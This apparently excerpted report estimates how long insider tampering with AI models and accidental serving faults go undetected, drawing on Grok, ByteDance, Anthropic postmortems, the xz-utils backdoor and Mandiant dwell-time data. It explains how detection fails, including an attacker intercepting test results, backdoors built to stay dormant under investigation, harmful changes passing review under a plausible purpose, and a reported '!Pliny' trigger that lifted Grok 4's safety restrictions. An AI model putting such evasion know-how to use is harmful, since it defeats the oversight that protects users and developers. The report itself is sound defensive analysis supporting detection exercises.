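The table gives timings for two cases of alleged or admitted tampering with AI systems, one backdoor in ordinary software and five accidental faults. For the accidental faults, "recognition" means finding the cause. All times count from the date the change took effect.

| Case | Took effect | First sign | Recognition | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, unauthorised prompt | 14 May 2025 | Same day | Within about 2 days | Not published |
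| ByteDance, alleged code tampering | June to July 2024 | Not published | By August, about 2 months | Not published |
| xz-utils, software backdoor | 24 February 2024 | 9 days | 33 days | 33 days in Debian |
| Claude, misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Early August | Within 30 days | 30 to 44 days |
| Claude, corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | Not given separately | Within 8 days | 8 days |
| Claude, faulty word selection | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Not given separately | Within 10 days for one model | 10 to 18 days |
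| Claude Code, lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Not given separately | Within 15 days | 15 days |
| Claude Code, word limits | 16 April 2026 | Not given separately | Within 4 days | 4 days |

Grok fits the first row of the earlier table. Its new instruction affected even answers about baseball and television, so q was high, and the public's enormous number of questions served as tests. Engadget reproduces xAI's explanation, which the company posted by 16 May.

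The ByteDance figure of about two months is much less certain. Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports that an internal memo dated the tampering to June and July 2024, and the company dismissed the intern in August. The figure covers the time from the alleged start to the dismissal, but the dates would also fit a delay of a few weeks or nearly three months. Colleagues may have seen the training go wrong long before anyone suspected sabotage. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) adds that, according to the company, the interference affected only a research project, not official ones.

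### Three faults in serving Claude

Accidents are a useful guide to monitoring because nobody is trying to hide them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models, in more detail than any published account of insider tampering.

The first began on 5 August 2025, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of requests affected never rose above 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

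On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers began giving high probabilities to words that didn't belong. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious errors. This affected two versions of Claude Opus for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third fault began when Anthropic tried to improve how Claude chooses its next word. The new code exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, and the bug sometimes excluded the most likely word. A workaround for a related problem had hidden the bug since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, thought it had probably affected Opus 3, and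 couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4. It did not publish the share of requests affected by the second or third fault.

The first fault shows how much longer detection can take than the simple model predicts. If Anthropic had run 1,000 random tests a day, each able to recognise a misrouted request, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would have lasted about three hours. Finding the cause took up to 30 days. At the same rate of testing, an expected delay of 30 days would mean that only one in 240 affected answers led to recognition. This calculation is only illustrative, because Anthropic hasn't said how many tests it ran and a single case can't establish an average.

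Several things made the faults hard to detect. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting. The early complaints looked like normal variation. Once the routing system sent someone to the wrong server, it tended to keep them there, so some users had repeated problems while others had none, and their reports conflicted. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce.

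After finding the cause of the first fault, Anthropic released a fix on 4 September, but the fix took until 16 September to reach all of the company's own service and Google's, and until 18 September to reach Amazon's. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records on 12 September that the company had identified the causes and put measures in place against each.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes similar trouble at the company in 2026, when an error made Claude Code repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The faulty change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the error harder to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

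In the other 2026 case, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude Code's final answers to 100 words unless a task required more. Weeks of testing showed no harm. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after release. Reviewers knew what the instruction said but did not predict its effect. If an insider proposed a harmful line and gave it a plausible purpose, it might pass the same review, and the insider could later call the damage an accident.

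### The xz-utils backdoor

The best-documented insider backdoor is the one in xz-utils, a set of tools that many Linux systems use to compress files. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first contribution by the attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, to October 2021. Jia Tan later became a maintainer with permission to publish releases. The first release with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024. The backdoor let the attacker run commands on affected systems without logging in.

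The first sign appeared on 4 March, when a tool for finding memory errors began reporting problems at the point where the backdoor started. On 8 March, Jia Tan published a supposed fix as a distraction, and the next day they released a new version of the backdoor that corrected the errors. A year earlier, they had also arranged for Google's automated testing service to send them its bug reports for the project. The model of independent tests fails when the attacker receives the results.

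Andres Freund, a developer outside the project, found the backdoor after noticing that logins on his test system were using too much processing power. His public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), reports that a login attempt took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He first thought someone had compromised the version packaged by Debian, a Linux distribution, but then found the problem was in the original project. He reported it privately on 28 March, 33 days after the release, and Debian went back to an older version the same day.

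The delay could easily have been longer. The backdoor was built not to run in some of the conditions an investigator would create, and part of it was in the published release files but not in the public source code. The extra half-second came mostly from a slow search through the computer's memory, so a more efficient version might not have attracted Freund's attention. Most Linux users had not yet received the affected versions, which limited the damage and the number of people who could notice the backdoor.

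A backdoor in a model's weights could be harder to find the way Freund found the one in xz-utils. Editing a weight doesn't slow the model down, because multiplying by the new number takes no longer than multiplying by the old one. Freund could also follow the altered program step by step until he reached the malicious code, but nobody can read a model's weights like that. However, an altered copy of a published model can be compared with the original in minutes, while xz-utils had no clean copy of the new release.

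### Measurements from ordinary break-ins

Security companies measure a similar period for break-ins to computer networks, called dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before anyone detects them. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, part of Google, gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had got jobs at the victim companies. Of the groups in these figures, those workers are the most like insiders who might change a model.

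In 14% of all cases, the victim learned about the break-in from the attacker. For ransomware, where criminals have to announce themselves to demand payment, the share was 44%. Someone who has tampered with a model has no reason to tell the victim, so the 14-day median probably understates how long tampering would go unnoticed. The 122-day figure may be closer, but it measures undetected access to a network, not an undetected change to a model.

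Companies also lose evidence when tampering goes unnoticed for long. Intrusions using the BRICKSTORM malware lasted an average of 393 days, while many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. A company that discovered an altered checkpoint after a year might therefore be unable to find out who changed it.

There is no known measured distribution of how long hidden tampering with models goes undetected. The nine-month delay in the 2028 scenario described earlier is fictional, and Banerjee himself doubts that such a widely active backdoor would go unnoticed for that long.

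### The sabotage nobody reports

Banerjee points out that the public never hears about the most successful sabotage operations, because victims don't want to admit that their systems were compromised and attackers don't publicise what they did. In his examples from Iran's nuclear programme, the CIA supplied flawed weapon designs, and the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. If AI companies have also had sabotage that the public hasn't heard about, the known cases would understate how often tampering happens and how long it lasts.

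The companies' own conduct gives this some support. According to Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, ByteDance confirmed its intern's dismissal only two months later, after rumours had spread online. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share as much technical detail as it did about its 2025 faults. Banerjee also cites evidence that a working trigger can get into a public model. Typing "!Pliny" reportedly removed Grok 4's safety restrictions, because its training data contained so many posts by Pliny, a security researcher who publishes ways around such restrictions. Banerjee knows of no evidence that anyone planted the trigger.

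A lack of reports is not evidence of attacks, since the public would also hear nothing if no attacks had happened. Suppose someone believes there is a 50% chance that an insider has put a backdoor in a major model, and a 90% chance that such an attack would stay secret. Hearing of no such case should lower their first estimate slightly, to about 47%.

The argument is stronger for delay than for frequency, because known cases leave out the slowest discoveries however many attacks there are. Suppose 200 backdoors were planted 1,000 days ago, half with an expected delay of 10 days before discovery and half with one of 10,000 days. By now, people would have found all of the first group but only about ten of the second. The average delay would be about 50 days for the known cases but about 5,000 days for all 200. This bias also affects Mandiant's figures, which include only detected intrusions.

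Companies could measure the delay directly by planting harmless backdoors in test copies of their models and timing how long uninformed staff take to find them. The exercises that Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund could collect these times and count the attempts that nobody detects before the exercise ends.
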